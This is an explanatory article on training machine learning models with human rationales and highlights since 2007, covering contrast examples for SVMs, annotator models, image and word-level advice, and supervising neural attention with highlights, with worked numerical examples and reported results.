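# Training machine learning models with human rationales and explanations, from 2007 onward

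## What is a rationale, and what can a learning algorithm do with one?

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as the text of a film review, with a label, the answer that a person considers correct. In learning from explanations, a person also records why the label is right for some or all of the examples. This line of research began with *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), in which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko trained a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on film reviews in which a reader had marked the phrases that justified each label. Later researchers extended the idea to images and to explanations written as sentences.

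### Highlights, sentences and rules

The survey *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) includes a very short film review labelled "negative". The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds, "I'm not going to waste any more words on it". Someone justifying the label could mark the words "extraordinarily horrendous", write a sentence saying that the reviewer thinks the film is terrible and not worth discussing, or state a general rule that any review calling a film horrendous is negative.

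All of these are explanations as Hase and Bansal (2021) use the word in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, where it means any data one might collect by asking a person, "Why does data point x have label y?" The marked phrase is a highlight and the sentence is a free-text rationale. Each belongs to a single example, and "rationale" covers both. A rule is also an explanation, but it can apply to reviews that nobody has labelled. Usage varies in the literature. Wiegreffe and Marasović, who catalogue 65 datasets of explanations, distinguish highlights, free text and "structured" explanations, which are sentences people write under constraints such as a fixed list of inference rules.

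A highlight can only mark what is already in the input, while a free-text rationale can add information. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of two sentences about a white race dog, one placing it on a track and the other in its owner's yard. The label is "contradiction", and the free-text rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that neither sentence states. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, note that researchers therefore expect free text to suit tasks that need reasoning or background knowledge.

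Highlights are also often incomplete. In the film review, "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to show the verdict, but the reviewer's refusal to waste more words is also evidence. Researchers typically ask annotators for enough evidence, not all of it. Zaidan and colleagues told theirs that they need not go out of their way to mark everything. An unmarked word may therefore still be relevant, which matters when an algorithm treats the absence of a mark as information.

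### The credit assignment problem

A learning algorithm works on numbers, so Zaidan and colleagues turned each review into a list of 17,744 numbers, or features, one for every word or punctuation mark that occurred at least four times in their collection. A feature was zero if its word was absent from the review. Their classifier had one adjustable number, called a weight, for each feature. To classify a review, it added up the weights of the words present, and the sign of the total determined the class. Training means searching for weights that lower the training loss, a number that measures how much the model's outputs disagree with the labels. The same principle applies to a neural network, though it has far more weights and builds its own features from the raw input.

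A label applies to the whole review, so "negative" alone supports lowering the weight of "film" or "words" as much as lowering the weight of "horrendous". Other reviews help, because "film" appears in both positive and negative ones. But many words are rare, and most reviews mix praise with criticism and plot summary. The training set also held at most 1,800 reviews against 17,744 weights, so very different sets of weights can fit the labels equally well. Working out which features of an input were responsible for its label is called the credit assignment problem, and Zaidan and colleagues proposed rationales as hints towards solving it.

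Without rationales, the usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that penalises weights for some undesirable property, most often being large. This narrows the choice of weights, but a preference for small weights is not based on any knowledge about films.

Two years earlier, Raghavan, Madani and Jones had illustrated the problem in *InterActive Feature Selection* with an example of two documents and two words. The first document contains word A once and word B twice, and belongs to the topic; the second contains A twice and B once, and does not. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding the weights of such a classifier, gives A and B weights of equal size and opposite sign, because nothing in the labels favours either word. If a person marks A as relevant and the program multiplies every count of A by ten, the weight of A becomes ten times the size of the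 weight of B.

Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people can give such advice, using eight volunteers and five topics. On average, the volunteers recognised 65% of the twenty most informative words and phrases, while a classifier that had seen fifty labelled documents found 38%. The volunteers took about 2.8 seconds to judge a word or phrase and about 14.3 seconds to judge a document. However, people can miss informative words. The same researchers' extended study, *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (2006), gives the example of "ct", an abbreviation for "cents" that strongly suggests a news item is about company earnings. A person who doesn't know the abbreviation will pass over it. The researchers also suggested that a reader could highlight relevant words while labelling a document. This is almost a rationale, but a rationale explains one label, and their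 program used each marked word as advice about the whole task.

### Target, input or prior

By 2021 there were many ways of feeding explanations to a model, and they looked unrelated. Hase and Bansal brought them into one framework by starting from a probabilistic description of ordinary training. Write X for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the model's weights. The learner seeks the θ that maximises

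p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

The left side is the probability of the weights given the data. On the right, p(Y | X, θ) is the probability of the observed labels if θ were correct, and p(θ) is the prior, the probability of each setting of the weights before the labels are observed. Probability for Data Science's chapter *Maximum A Posteriori Estimation* illustrates a prior with a car expected to be travelling at 65 miles per hour, give or take 5. If a gauge with an error of the same size reads 75, the most probable speed is 70, halfway between expectation and measurement. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum to minimise, −log p(Y | X, θ) − log p(θ). The first term is the training loss and the second is a regularisation term, so a regulariser that favours small weights amounts to a prior belief that they are small.

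An explanation can enter this formula in the place of Y, of X or of p(θ).

A rationale can serve as an auxiliary target alongside the label Y, so that the model must produce both. In the arrangement that Hartmann and Sonntag describe, one part of the model predicts the label while another marks the relevant words or writes an explanatory sentence, and the two parts share most of their weights. The hope is that what the shared weights learn from producing explanations will also help with classification.

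An explanation can be added to the input X, so that the model reads it along with the review. But new reviews arrive without explanations, and a sentence such as "the reviewer hated it" gives the label away, a problem known as label leakage. Hase and Bansal warn that one could then mistake the work of human labellers for an improvement in the model. Some methods avoid both difficulties by retrieving explanations written for training examples, or by showing the model the same set of explanations for every input. Hase and Bansal's 2022 version of *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* adds in-context learning, in which a large language model reads a few explained examples just before the question and its weights don't change.

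An explanation used as a prior changes which model weights are considered probable before training. A person who marks the word "horrendous" hasn't said anything about weights, so the explanation has to be translated into a distribution over them. Hase and Bansal write this translation as an interpretation function, p(θ | {e}) = I({e}), where θ is the weights and {e} is the set of explanations. Somebody has to choose the function I or have the system learn it.

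The explanation penalty is one such choice. Researchers compute an attribution map, which scores each word by its estimated influence on the model's output, and compare it with the highlight. In Hartmann and Sonntag's notation the loss becomes L = L_CLS + L_EXP, where L_CLS is the ordinary classification loss and L_EXP adds up, word by word, the distance between the human mark (usually 1 or 0) and the model's score. The penalty is therefore higher for a model that relies on "film" and ignores "horrendous", even when it classifies the review correctly. Relying on "waste any more words" also raises the penalty if the annotator stopped after the first phrase. The penalty is not a prior in the textbook sense, since attribution maps depend on the inputs, but Hase and Bansal use the word loosely for anything that shapes the distribution over weights.

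Automatic labelling also belongs under this heading, though less obviously. The rule about horrendous films becomes a labelling function, a small program that returns "negative" when a review contains the word "horrendous" and otherwise abstains. Running it over thousands of unread reviews produces new labelled examples, some of them wrong. Hase and Bansal count these examples as draws from a prior rather than as targets, because the labels come from someone's interpretation of the explanation and not from a person who read the reviews.

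The classification matters less than one might think, and Hase and Bansal give a small regression problem that shows why. Let y equal θ times x, plus noise, where θ is a single unknown weight with a Normal (bell-shaped) prior. A teacher who wants the learner to arrive at a particular estimate of θ can either change the prior or add one data point that copies an existing x and gives it a new y.

Suppose the noise has variance 1, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 2). The most probable θ is the sum of the products xy, which is 6, divided by the sum of the squares of x plus 1, which is also 6, so the estimate is 1. The teacher knows that the slope should be 2. If she adds the point (1, 8), the estimate becomes (6 + 8)/(6 + 1) = 2. If she instead keeps the data and replaces the prior with one of mean 4 and variance ½, the estimate is (6 + 8)/(5 + 2)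 = 2. The two estimates agree because the formula is a product to which each data point contributes one factor, and the factor for the extra point can be grouped with the data or with the prior without changing the result.

A second example makes the same point about inputs and priors. Suppose the slope relating y to a feature x₁ depends on a switch x₂, which is 0 or 1. The predictions are identical whether the model receives x₂ as another input or x₂ is used to select the weight on x₁. Similarly, an instruction such as "give travel times by car" can be treated as part of the question or as a statement of which task the model should perform.

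Hase and Bansal offer these as illustrations and say that neural language models would need a more serious analysis. The equivalence does not mean that the roles work equally well in practice. In the studies they reviewed, using free-text explanations as targets had made no difference to accuracy. In their own experiments, retrieving explanations as inputs worked on an artificial task but not on three existing datasets. The framework does establish that a penalty, a batch of automatically labelled reviews and an extra output can all convey the same piece of knowledge, so comparing them means comparing ways of conveying it.

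The point predates the framework, since Yaser Abu-Mostafa was studying "hints" in the early 1990s. These are facts about the function to be learned that hold independently of the training examples. In *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992) and the review *Hints* (1995), he represented each hint to the algorithm by artificial examples and treated the real data as one more hint. A typical hint is that the output should move in only one direction as some input increases. Sill and Abu-Mostafa applied this hint to credit card data in *Monotonicity Hints*. Girosi and Chan (1995), in *Prior knowledge and the creation of "virtual" examples for RBF networks*, described both ways to use a known symmetry, as a constraint on the model and as a source of "virtual" examples. A rationale is much more local than hints of this kind, which concern the whole function, and the algorithm has to generalise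 from it as it does from the label.

### Shortcuts, plausibility and faithfulness

The 2007 work aimed to reach the same accuracy with fewer labelled reviews. It has since become at least as important to keep models from relying on the wrong features, which can happen without lowering their scores. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal token visible on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions.

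An ordinary test will not expose this, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and the grass is still there. The failure appears under distribution shift, a difference between training and test data, as when the X-rays come from a new hospital. More labels of the same kind do not solve the problem either. If nearly every cow stands on grass, grass predicts cows just as well in ten times as many photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities to learn such shortcuts. The argument for rationales is that a highlight on the cow supplies the information the labels lack. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give the example of argument classifiers that rely on the vocabulary of particular topics, but they still describe the conditions under which rationales help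 as an open question.

To find out whether highlights have changed what a model relies on, and not only how often it is right, researchers have to examine the model's own explanations. Plausibility is how well such an explanation agrees with a human rationale, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually determined the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing models that give rationales, point out that a model's explanation can agree with people's without showing that the model used the evidence it cites. Plausibility and faithfulness differ most when a separate component learns from human examples to write the explanations, a case that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Such a component might give the convincing explanation that the reviewer called the film horrendous, even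 though the classifier based its prediction on the director's name.

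## How did highlighted phrases first improve a classifier?

The first method for training on highlights assumed that if a reader marks a phrase as a reason to call a review positive, the review should look less positive without that phrase. It may still look positive, because the reviewer may have praised the film elsewhere. For every highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without it, called a contrast example, and required their classifier to be more confident in the correct label for the original than for the copy.

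### From a deleted phrase to a constraint

The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM). Write x for a review's list of features, w for the list of weights and y for the label, which is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The review's score, w·x, is the sum of its features times their weights. An SVM requires every training review to score on the correct side of zero with some room to spare:

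(w·x)y ≥ 1

Many sets of weights may satisfy this requirement, and the hard-margin SVM uses the set with the smallest ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights. In practice, a few reviews never meet the requirement, so each review gets a slack variable ξ, the amount by which it may fall short. The requirement becomes (w·x)y ≥ 1 − ξ, and the SVM minimises ½‖w‖² + CΣξ, where C sets the penalty for falling short.

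For each contrast example v, Zaidan and colleagues added another requirement:

w·(x − v)y ≥ µ(1 − ξ)

The left side is the drop in score, measured in the direction of the label, when the phrase is removed. The drop must be at least µ, a number the researchers choose, unless the constraint's own slack allows a smaller one. This slack has a separate penalty weight, C_contrast, which should be lower than C if the highlights are noisier than the labels.

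Standard SVM software has no place for a constraint on a pair of examples, but dividing both sides by µ solves the problem:

w·[(x − v)/µ]y ≥ 1 − ξ

This is the ordinary constraint with (x − v)/µ in place of the review. Zaidan and colleagues therefore computed that list of numbers for every highlight, gave it the review's label, and added it to the training set as a "pseudoexample" with its own penalty for slack. The software needs no other change. The bias, a constant that most SVMs add to every score, is easy to get wrong. Programmers usually implement it as an extra feature that equals 1 in every review. The original and the copy both contain that 1, so it cancels in the subtraction and the pseudoexample must have a 0 there.

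A pseudo-example is in effect a tiny extra review made of the distinctive words in a highlight. The features record only whether a word is present, so x and v differ only in words that the deletion removed from the review altogether. For example, the annotators' instructions included the sample highlight "the romance was enchanting". Almost any review will contain "the" and "was" somewhere else, so those words cancel, leaving "romance" and "enchanting", or just "enchanting" if "romance" also appears elsewhere.

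### A review of three words

Suppose a positive review consists of the words "enchanting", "film" and "Tuesday". Zaidan and colleagues scaled every review's list of features to length 1, which here gives each word the value 1/√3, or 0.577. With a hard margin and no bias, the weights must satisfy 0.577 × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≥ 1, so they must add up to at least 1.73. Training minimizes the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when the three are equal, so "Tuesday" gets the same weight as "enchanting", 0.58.

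Now a reader highlights "enchanting", and µ is 1. Deleting the word lowers the score by 0.577 × w₁, so the contrast constraint requires w₁ ≥ 1.73. That weight alone satisfies the label's requirement, so the other two weights drop to zero.

The weights depend on the settings. With µ = ½, they are 0.87 for "enchanting" and 0.43 for each of the others. With µ below ⅓, the highlight changes nothing, because "enchanting" already supplied a third of the score. Slack also weakens the effect. If µ and C_contrast are both 1 and the label's constraint stays strict, the best weights are 0.96 for the highlighted word and 0.38 for each of the other two. A real training set has thousands of such constraints on the same weights, so Zaidan and colleagues chose µ, C and C_contrast by cross-validation, training on some of the reviews and checking accuracy on others.

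### What the highlights added on film reviews

One of the researchers, who knew each review's correct label, highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases per review in 1,800 reviews. Another 200 reviews served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, the ordinary SVM classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly, and the SVM with contrast examples classified 92.2% correctly, making 32% fewer errors. Both figures are averages over nine overlapping training sets. The difference was statistically significant, though it amounts to about seven reviews out of 200. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave most of the gain.

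Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, reran the method with the same reviews and human highlights before testing highlights produced by software. The human highlights raised accuracy from 88.56% to 91.61%. They tried around 3,000 combinations of µ, C and C_contrast, and reported that the best combination for the test set would have reached 92.67%, so tuning alone could account for the gap between their result and the original one. The rerun shows that the 2007 gain was not an artifact of the original implementation, but because it used the same highlights, it can't show that other people's would work as well.

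Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary SVMs on altered reviews to find out which parts of the text mattered. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, so the annotator had evidently marked much of the useful evidence. Training on only the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy even further. Turning each highlight into a separate training example recovered some of the loss, but accuracy stayed below the baseline.

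These separate highlights are nearly the same as the contrast method's pseudo-examples, but they were useful as an addition to the full reviews and a poor replacement for them. An SVM can pick up many faint regularities in a full review that no reader would think to mark. A classifier trained only on highlights may also do worse because it had no plot summaries to learn from, and the test reviews are full of them.

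### Predicting what the annotator will mark

The contrast method uses a highlight only by deleting it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, instead asked how a highlight comes about. Suppose that a reader judges films by something like a list of word weights, θ, and marks phrases in which the weights are large. The marks are then noisy evidence about θ, and a good set of weights should explain both the labels and the marks. Training looks for the θ and φ that maximise

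∏ p(y | x, θ) · p(r | x, y, θ, φ)

multiplied by a prior that favours small values. The product runs over the training reviews, r is the set of highlights in a review, and φ describes the annotator's habits. The first factor is an ordinary probabilistic classifier. The second is a model of the annotator, and because θ appears in it too, the learner can gain by changing the classifier's weights so that the highlights become less surprising. New reviews need no highlights, since only the first factor is used to classify them.

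The annotator model tags every word in a review as I (inside a highlight) or O (outside). It is a conditional random field, a standard model that assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tags at once. It uses whether each word's weight in θ supports or opposes the review's label. It also uses the shape of highlights, since people mark whole phrases and tend to stop at a full stop or at the end of a verb phrase. The model can therefore account for a highlighted "the" by its neighbours, without giving it a large weight.

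Zaidan and Eisner give the example of the word "succeeds" in a positive review, with a weight of 0.13. Two smooth functions convert this weight into a value of about 0.085 for relevance and about 0.045 for not being evidence against the label. The program learned φ values of 14.68 and 15.30 for the two, respectively. Multiplying each value by its φ and adding the products gives 1.94, so the odds that the annotator highlights "succeeds" are e^1.94, or about seven, times those for a word of weight zero. Training uses this relationship in reverse, so if the annotator did highlight the word, a larger weight becomes more plausible.

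The annotator model distinguishes words only by their weights in the classifier, except for a few punctuation marks and five words, such as "not" and "very", that often begin a highlight. Giving φ an entry for each word would predict the highlights better, because the model could learn directly that this annotator marks "great". Zaidan and Eisner ruled this out because φ would then account for the highlights without any change to θ.

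The two factors also needed balancing, because 100 reviews have only 100 labels to predict but about 74,000 tags. When Zaidan and Eisner gave each prediction equal weight, the program predicted the highlights better but classified reviews noticeably worse. So they multiplied the highlight term (the logarithm of the second factor) by a constant, typically between 1/300 and 1/50, which they chose using separate development data. The program then alternated between improving φ with θ fixed and improving θ with φ fixed.

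To test whether the approach depended on one person's style, the researchers collected highlights on 100 reviews from new annotators. The table shows the percentage of test reviews classified correctly after training on 100 reviews, for the original annotator (A0) and three new ones. The log-linear classifier is the probabilistic one in the formula above.

| Annotator | SVM | SVM with contrast examples | Log-linear classifier | Log-linear with annotator model |
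|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 72 | 75 | 71 | 76 |
| A3 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 76 |
| A4 | 72 | 74 | 71 | 77 |
| A5 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 74 |

The annotator model raised accuracy by three to six points for every annotator, and contrast examples raised it by one to three. Each point represents only two test reviews, and not all the differences were significant. With 20 training reviews, the two methods were within a point of each other. With larger training sets, for which only A0's highlights existed, the annotator model remained more accurate, but the difference was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews.

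Annotators' individual habits mattered. With A4's highlights, accuracy was 77% using the φ learned from A4 and 73% using the φ learned from A3, compared with 71% without highlights. The finer details of phrasing mattered much less. The full φ had 115 entries, most of them about punctuation and grammar. Six entries gave almost all of the improvement in classification, which was the aim, and the rest improved only the prediction of the highlights.

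### Removing part of a picture

Zaidan and Eisner thought their model more broadly useful than contrast examples, partly because of how each handles images. Most words are absent from most reviews, so a review without "enchanting" is still normal, but an image has no such default for a missing part. The 2007 paper gives the example of someone who highlights the crossing in the middle of a handwritten 8 because it distinguishes the 8 from a 0. Painting the crossing white or black removes that evidence but also creates new shapes that the classifier will treat as features.

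Donahue and Grauman (2011), in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, kept the contrast method and avoided the difficulty by not changing the pixels. Their program sorted many small patches from each image into 500 types and represented the image by how often each type occurred. An annotator drew a polygon around the region that decided the label, such as the sink in a kitchen. To make the contrast example, the program left out the patches inside the polygon, much as Zaidan and colleagues had left out words.

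Donahue and Grauman tested contrast examples on photographs of 15 kinds of scene, with highlights from 545 online workers. The workers chose the wrong scene 21.5% of the time, and those annotations were kept. Performance was measured by average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the right images near the top. Contrast examples gave the best result for 13 of the 15 scenes, compared with ordinary training, training on the highlighted regions alone, and automatically choosing the most informative patch types. Some gains over ordinary training were useful, such as those for kitchens (0.120 to 0.140) and coasts (0.424 to 0.451). Others were tiny, such as the gain for offices (0.1051 to 0.1052), so the count of 13 makes the result look stronger than it is.

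The other task was to predict whether visitors to a rating website had found the person in a photograph attractive. For men, with 100 training images per class, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.0% when the researchers drew the highlights themselves. With highlights from 104 online workers, it stayed at 54.9%. Donahue and Grauman suggest that one annotator's taste is more consistent than a crowd's, and so easier to learn. For women the highlights made little difference, and with 25 images per class the researchers' own highlights lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.0% to 53.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so none of these classifiers had learned much.

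Donahue and Grauman also let annotators name attributes, such as "smiling" or "youth", instead of drawing a region. Existing detectors had scored every face for these attributes, and the contrast example was the same face with the named scores reduced. On photographs of celebrities, naming attributes image by image raised accuracy for men from 59.0% to 62.4% but did not help for women. Applying one short list of attributes to every image in a class raised accuracy by 3.5 points for men and 3.9 for women. The labels were less reliable here, because the researchers had sorted the celebrities into attractive and unattractive themselves and labeled only 8 of the 84 women unattractive.

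### Advice about words, without documents

A list of words that applies to a whole class doesn't explain the label of any single example. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, used this kind of advice to train text classifiers without any labelled documents. Their users labelled words instead, such as marking "puck" as a hockey word when the task was to separate messages about baseball from messages about hockey.

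The program turns this advice into a target: among unlabelled messages that contain "puck", the model should on average give hockey a probability of 90%. The 90% is a rule of thumb, and the same figure served for every labelled word. The penalty for missing the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ p̂(y) log [p̂(y) / p(y)]

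Here p̂ is the target and p is the model's average prediction over those messages. If the average for hockey is 60%, the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and it falls to zero at 90%. The target applies only to the average, so the model can still classify an individual message about a baseball player as baseball even if it mentions a puck.

Few words have labels, so many sets of weights would meet the targets. Druck and colleagues added the usual preference for small weights, which helps here by spreading weight to unlabelled words. Messages that contain "puck" often contain "goal", and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one, so "goal" acquires a weight although nobody labelled it. The same preference gave weight to "Tuesday" in the three-word review, but here there are many unlabelled messages, and a word that appeared with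 "puck" by chance in one would not keep appearing with it in others.

How well this works depends on having the right words. Druck and colleagues measured performance with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds) and runs from 0 to 1. When a simulated expert with access to the true labels supplied about 44 words for film reviews, the F-score was 0.80. When an automatic clustering of the reviews proposed 50 words, the simulated expert accepted only about five, and the score fell to 0.62. For texts about baseball and hockey, the two scores were 0.95 and 0.92. Topics like these have characteristic words, while people express opinions of films in a much wider range of words. In trials with three real users, labelling words was considerably quicker than labelling documents.

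Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, combined labelled documents with experts' rankings of words. For film reviews, an expert might state that "terrific" should weigh at least as much as "lively", "lively" as much as "muddy", and "muddy" as much as "terrible". Each neighbouring pair becomes a constraint on the words' weights, w_α − w_β ≥ ρ. Training learns the distances between the weights from the data. It also chooses ρ, the minimum gap, using an objective that rewards larger values of ρ, and keeps the weights within upper and lower limits.

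Small and colleagues applied their method mainly to medical literature reviews. Someone reviewing the evidence on a clinical question typically has to screen between 2,000 and 5,000 abstracts, most of them irrelevant. Small and colleagues remark that doctors are not keen to write a rationale for each one. A ranked list of terms takes far less work. For a review of proton beam therapy, a clinician provided 70 terms that suggest relevance, sorted into six ranks, and 11 that suggest irrelevance, sorted into three. On this collection and another on lung disease, the ranked SVM did better than both an ordinary SVM and Druck and colleagues' method, most clearly when labelled abstracts were scarce. Druck and colleagues' method was at a disadvantage because it does not use the labels.

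Small and colleagues also report beating the contrast method on film reviews. This result is weak evidence about how ranks compare with highlights, because no person ranked the words. A program picked 75 words by how well they separated the labelled reviews, so Small and colleagues' method had a close to ideal list, while the contrast method used one reader's highlights.

Zaidan and Eisner had objected to labelled words for a different reason. In the phrase "Apple shares up 3%", the word "Apple" may trigger several features, including the exact string, its lower-case form, its part of speech and its sense as a company. An annotator who labels features has to know which of these the program uses, and the labels become much less useful when somebody builds a better program. Highlighting the phrase doesn't depend on a particular set of features, but the learner must then work out which part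 of the phrase mattered, which is a smaller version of the credit assignment problem it began with.

### The text outside the highlight

Annotators leave evidence unmarked, and the contrast method has nothing to offer for it. In the three-word review it drove the weights of both unmarked words to zero. Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, responded with residue examples, which are the reverse of contrast examples: everything is deleted except one highlighted phrase. They then required the full document to score higher than the residue, r, by a margin:

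w·(x − r) ≥ µ(1 − ξ)

There is no y because residue examples were made only for positive documents. The difference x − r is now the text outside the highlight, so the constraint puts weight on unmarked words. In the three-word case with µ = 1, a residue constraint alone would give "film" and "Tuesday" weights of 0.87 each and "enchanting" a weight of 0. With both constraints, the highlighted word has a weight of 1.73 and the others have 0.87 each.

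Abedin and colleagues applied this to aviation incident reports that flight crews and controllers had submitted to a NASA programme. The task was to identify which of 14 causes, such as fatigue or bad weather, had contributed to each incident. They had 1,233 training reports with 5,482 highlights, and 1,000 test reports. They also tried a simpler use of the highlights, turning each highlighted phrase into a feature that is 1 when the phrase occurs in a report. All figures in the table are percentages.

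| Training | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words only | 50.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| With contrast examples | 49.9 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| With residue examples | 36.9 | 72.8 | 49.0 |
| With highlighted phrases as features | 56.0 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| With phrase features, contrast and residue examples | 39.7 | 66.0 | 49.5 |

Contrast examples, so effective on film reviews, added one point. Residue examples added almost seven, but that gain is suspicious because recall doubled while precision fell by 14 points, as happens when a classifier simply answers yes more often. Each residue constraint acts as an extra positive example made from the text outside the highlight, much of it ordinary narrative, and the baseline received no such examples. The gain also vanished when residue examples alone were added to the phrase features, which left the F-score at 45.8. A final version, which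 deleted or kept several phrases at a time and also added negative examples, reached 52.9, though Abedin and colleagues call this result preliminary.

Their analysis of 62 false alarms from that final version is more informative than the scores. In 21 of them, the decisive word referred to the right cause, but that cause had played no part in the incident, as when a pilot mentioned in passing that a controller was busy. In another 17, the word appeared in a context where it was not evidence of the cause. "Damage" is good evidence that equipment was lacking or faulty, except when a report mentions "minimal damage" as the result of the incident. One pilot wrote of becoming disoriented and getting into "a dangerous attitude", meaning the angle of the aircraft. The annotators had often highlighted "attitude" as evidence of a pilot's state of mind, so the classifier wrongly identified the pilot's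 attitude as a cause. The SVM had a single weight for "attitude", so it could not distinguish the two meanings, however carefully people highlighted the word.

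## Can a network be trained to attend to what people highlight?

A neural network can separate the two meanings of "attitude" that the SVM confused, because it computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for each occurrence of a word, and the surrounding words affect the result. Many networks combine these vectors by attention. The network gives each word i a score sᵢ, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1,

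aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and classifies the text from the weighted average of the word vectors. If four words have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get 0.10 each. Normally the network learns its attention from the labels alone. But attention weights rate the words of a single text, as a highlight does, so researchers have tried to train the one to resemble the other.

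### Selecting words before classifying

With attention, every word still has some influence on the prediction. A stricter design, usually called select-then-predict, has one module pick words and a second module classify the text from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) and tested it on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate.

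Their selector sets zₜ to 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it drops. Training minimises the error of the predicted rating plus

λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term penalizes every selected word, and the second penalizes every switch between selecting and skipping. Three adjacent words in mid-sentence add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so the selector learns to select phrases. Since each word is either selected or skipped, training can't improve a selection by small adjustments. Instead, it samples several selections for each review and makes those with a lower loss more likely.

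Lei and colleagues used no human highlights in training. For appearance, 96% of the words their selector picked came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention network that picked about as many words. Human highlights can be used to supervise either design, as targets for which words a selector keeps or where an attention network puts its weight.

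### Weighting sentences by their chance of being rationales

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace were the first to train a neural text classifier on rationales, in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016). Their convolutional network slides filters over runs of three to five words and keeps each filter's strongest response, which gives one vector per sentence. Training has two steps.

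In the first, the network learns to sort sentences into three classes. A sentence that contains a highlight is a positive rationale if the document is positive and a negative rationale if the document is negative. All other sentences are neutral. In the second step, the network adds up the sentence vectors to represent the document, multiplying each by

max(p_pos, p_neg)

the larger of its estimated probabilities of being a positive or a negative rationale. A sentence with a 70% chance of being a positive rationale and a 10% chance of being a negative one gets a weight of 0.7. A plot summary that is 90% likely to be neutral gets at most 0.1. The network then learns to predict the document's label from this sum. New documents need no highlights, because the network estimates the probabilities itself.

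This network correctly classified 90.4% of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, compared with 88.9% for the SVM with contrast examples and 86.7% for a similar network that learned its sentence weights from labels alone. In the other four tasks, the network used full articles about clinical trials to judge whether each trial had guarded against a particular source of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. These articles average about 300 sentences, and most contain no more than one rationale. On these tasks, the rationales added 2.2 to 6.3 points over attention learned from labels.

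Some of this gain may come from extra labels, since a positive rationale is in effect a short labelled example. The method worked less well when Zhang and colleagues removed this label information by merging positive and negative rationales into one class.

### Converting highlights into attention

A highlight marks every word of a phrase equally. One hotel guest wrote "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", and an annotator highlighted the whole passage to explain the rating for cleanliness. A well-trained network would give most of its attention to words like "cleanest", "clean" and "bathroom", and little to "so" or "was".

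Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, measured how much this difference reduces accuracy. They first obtained high-quality attention, which they call the oracle, from a network trained on a large set of labelled hotel reviews. They then trained new classifiers on only 200 reviews per task, and averaged accuracy over three tasks (location, cleanliness and service). Training attention to imitate the human highlights barely raised accuracy, from 84.9% with no attention supervision to 85.2%, while training it to imitate the oracle raised accuracy to 90.0%.

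In practice someone with 200 labelled reviews has no oracle. Bao and colleagues therefore trained a converter from highlights to attention on a different subject, beer, for which labels were plentiful. A classifier of beer reviews supplied the attention, and a selector of the kind Lei and colleagues had designed supplied the highlights, since nobody had annotated tens of thousands of reviews by hand. For each word the converter receives its vector, whether it is highlighted, and how often the word appears in highlights generally. Its loss is

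max(0, 1 − cos(a, b) − 0.1)

where a and b are the two lists of attention weights and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The loss is zero once the cosine reaches 0.9. Another term in training makes the vectors of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the converter also works on hotels.

The converter then turned the human highlights on the 200 hotel reviews into attention weights, and a new classifier learned from both the weights and the labels. Its accuracy averaged 88.4%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between raw highlights and the oracle. A classifier without rationales needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews to match it on the three tasks. The method reduces the number of labels needed only where a related task has many, and here each aspect of beer had at least 30,000 labelled reviews.

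### Supervising a pretrained network

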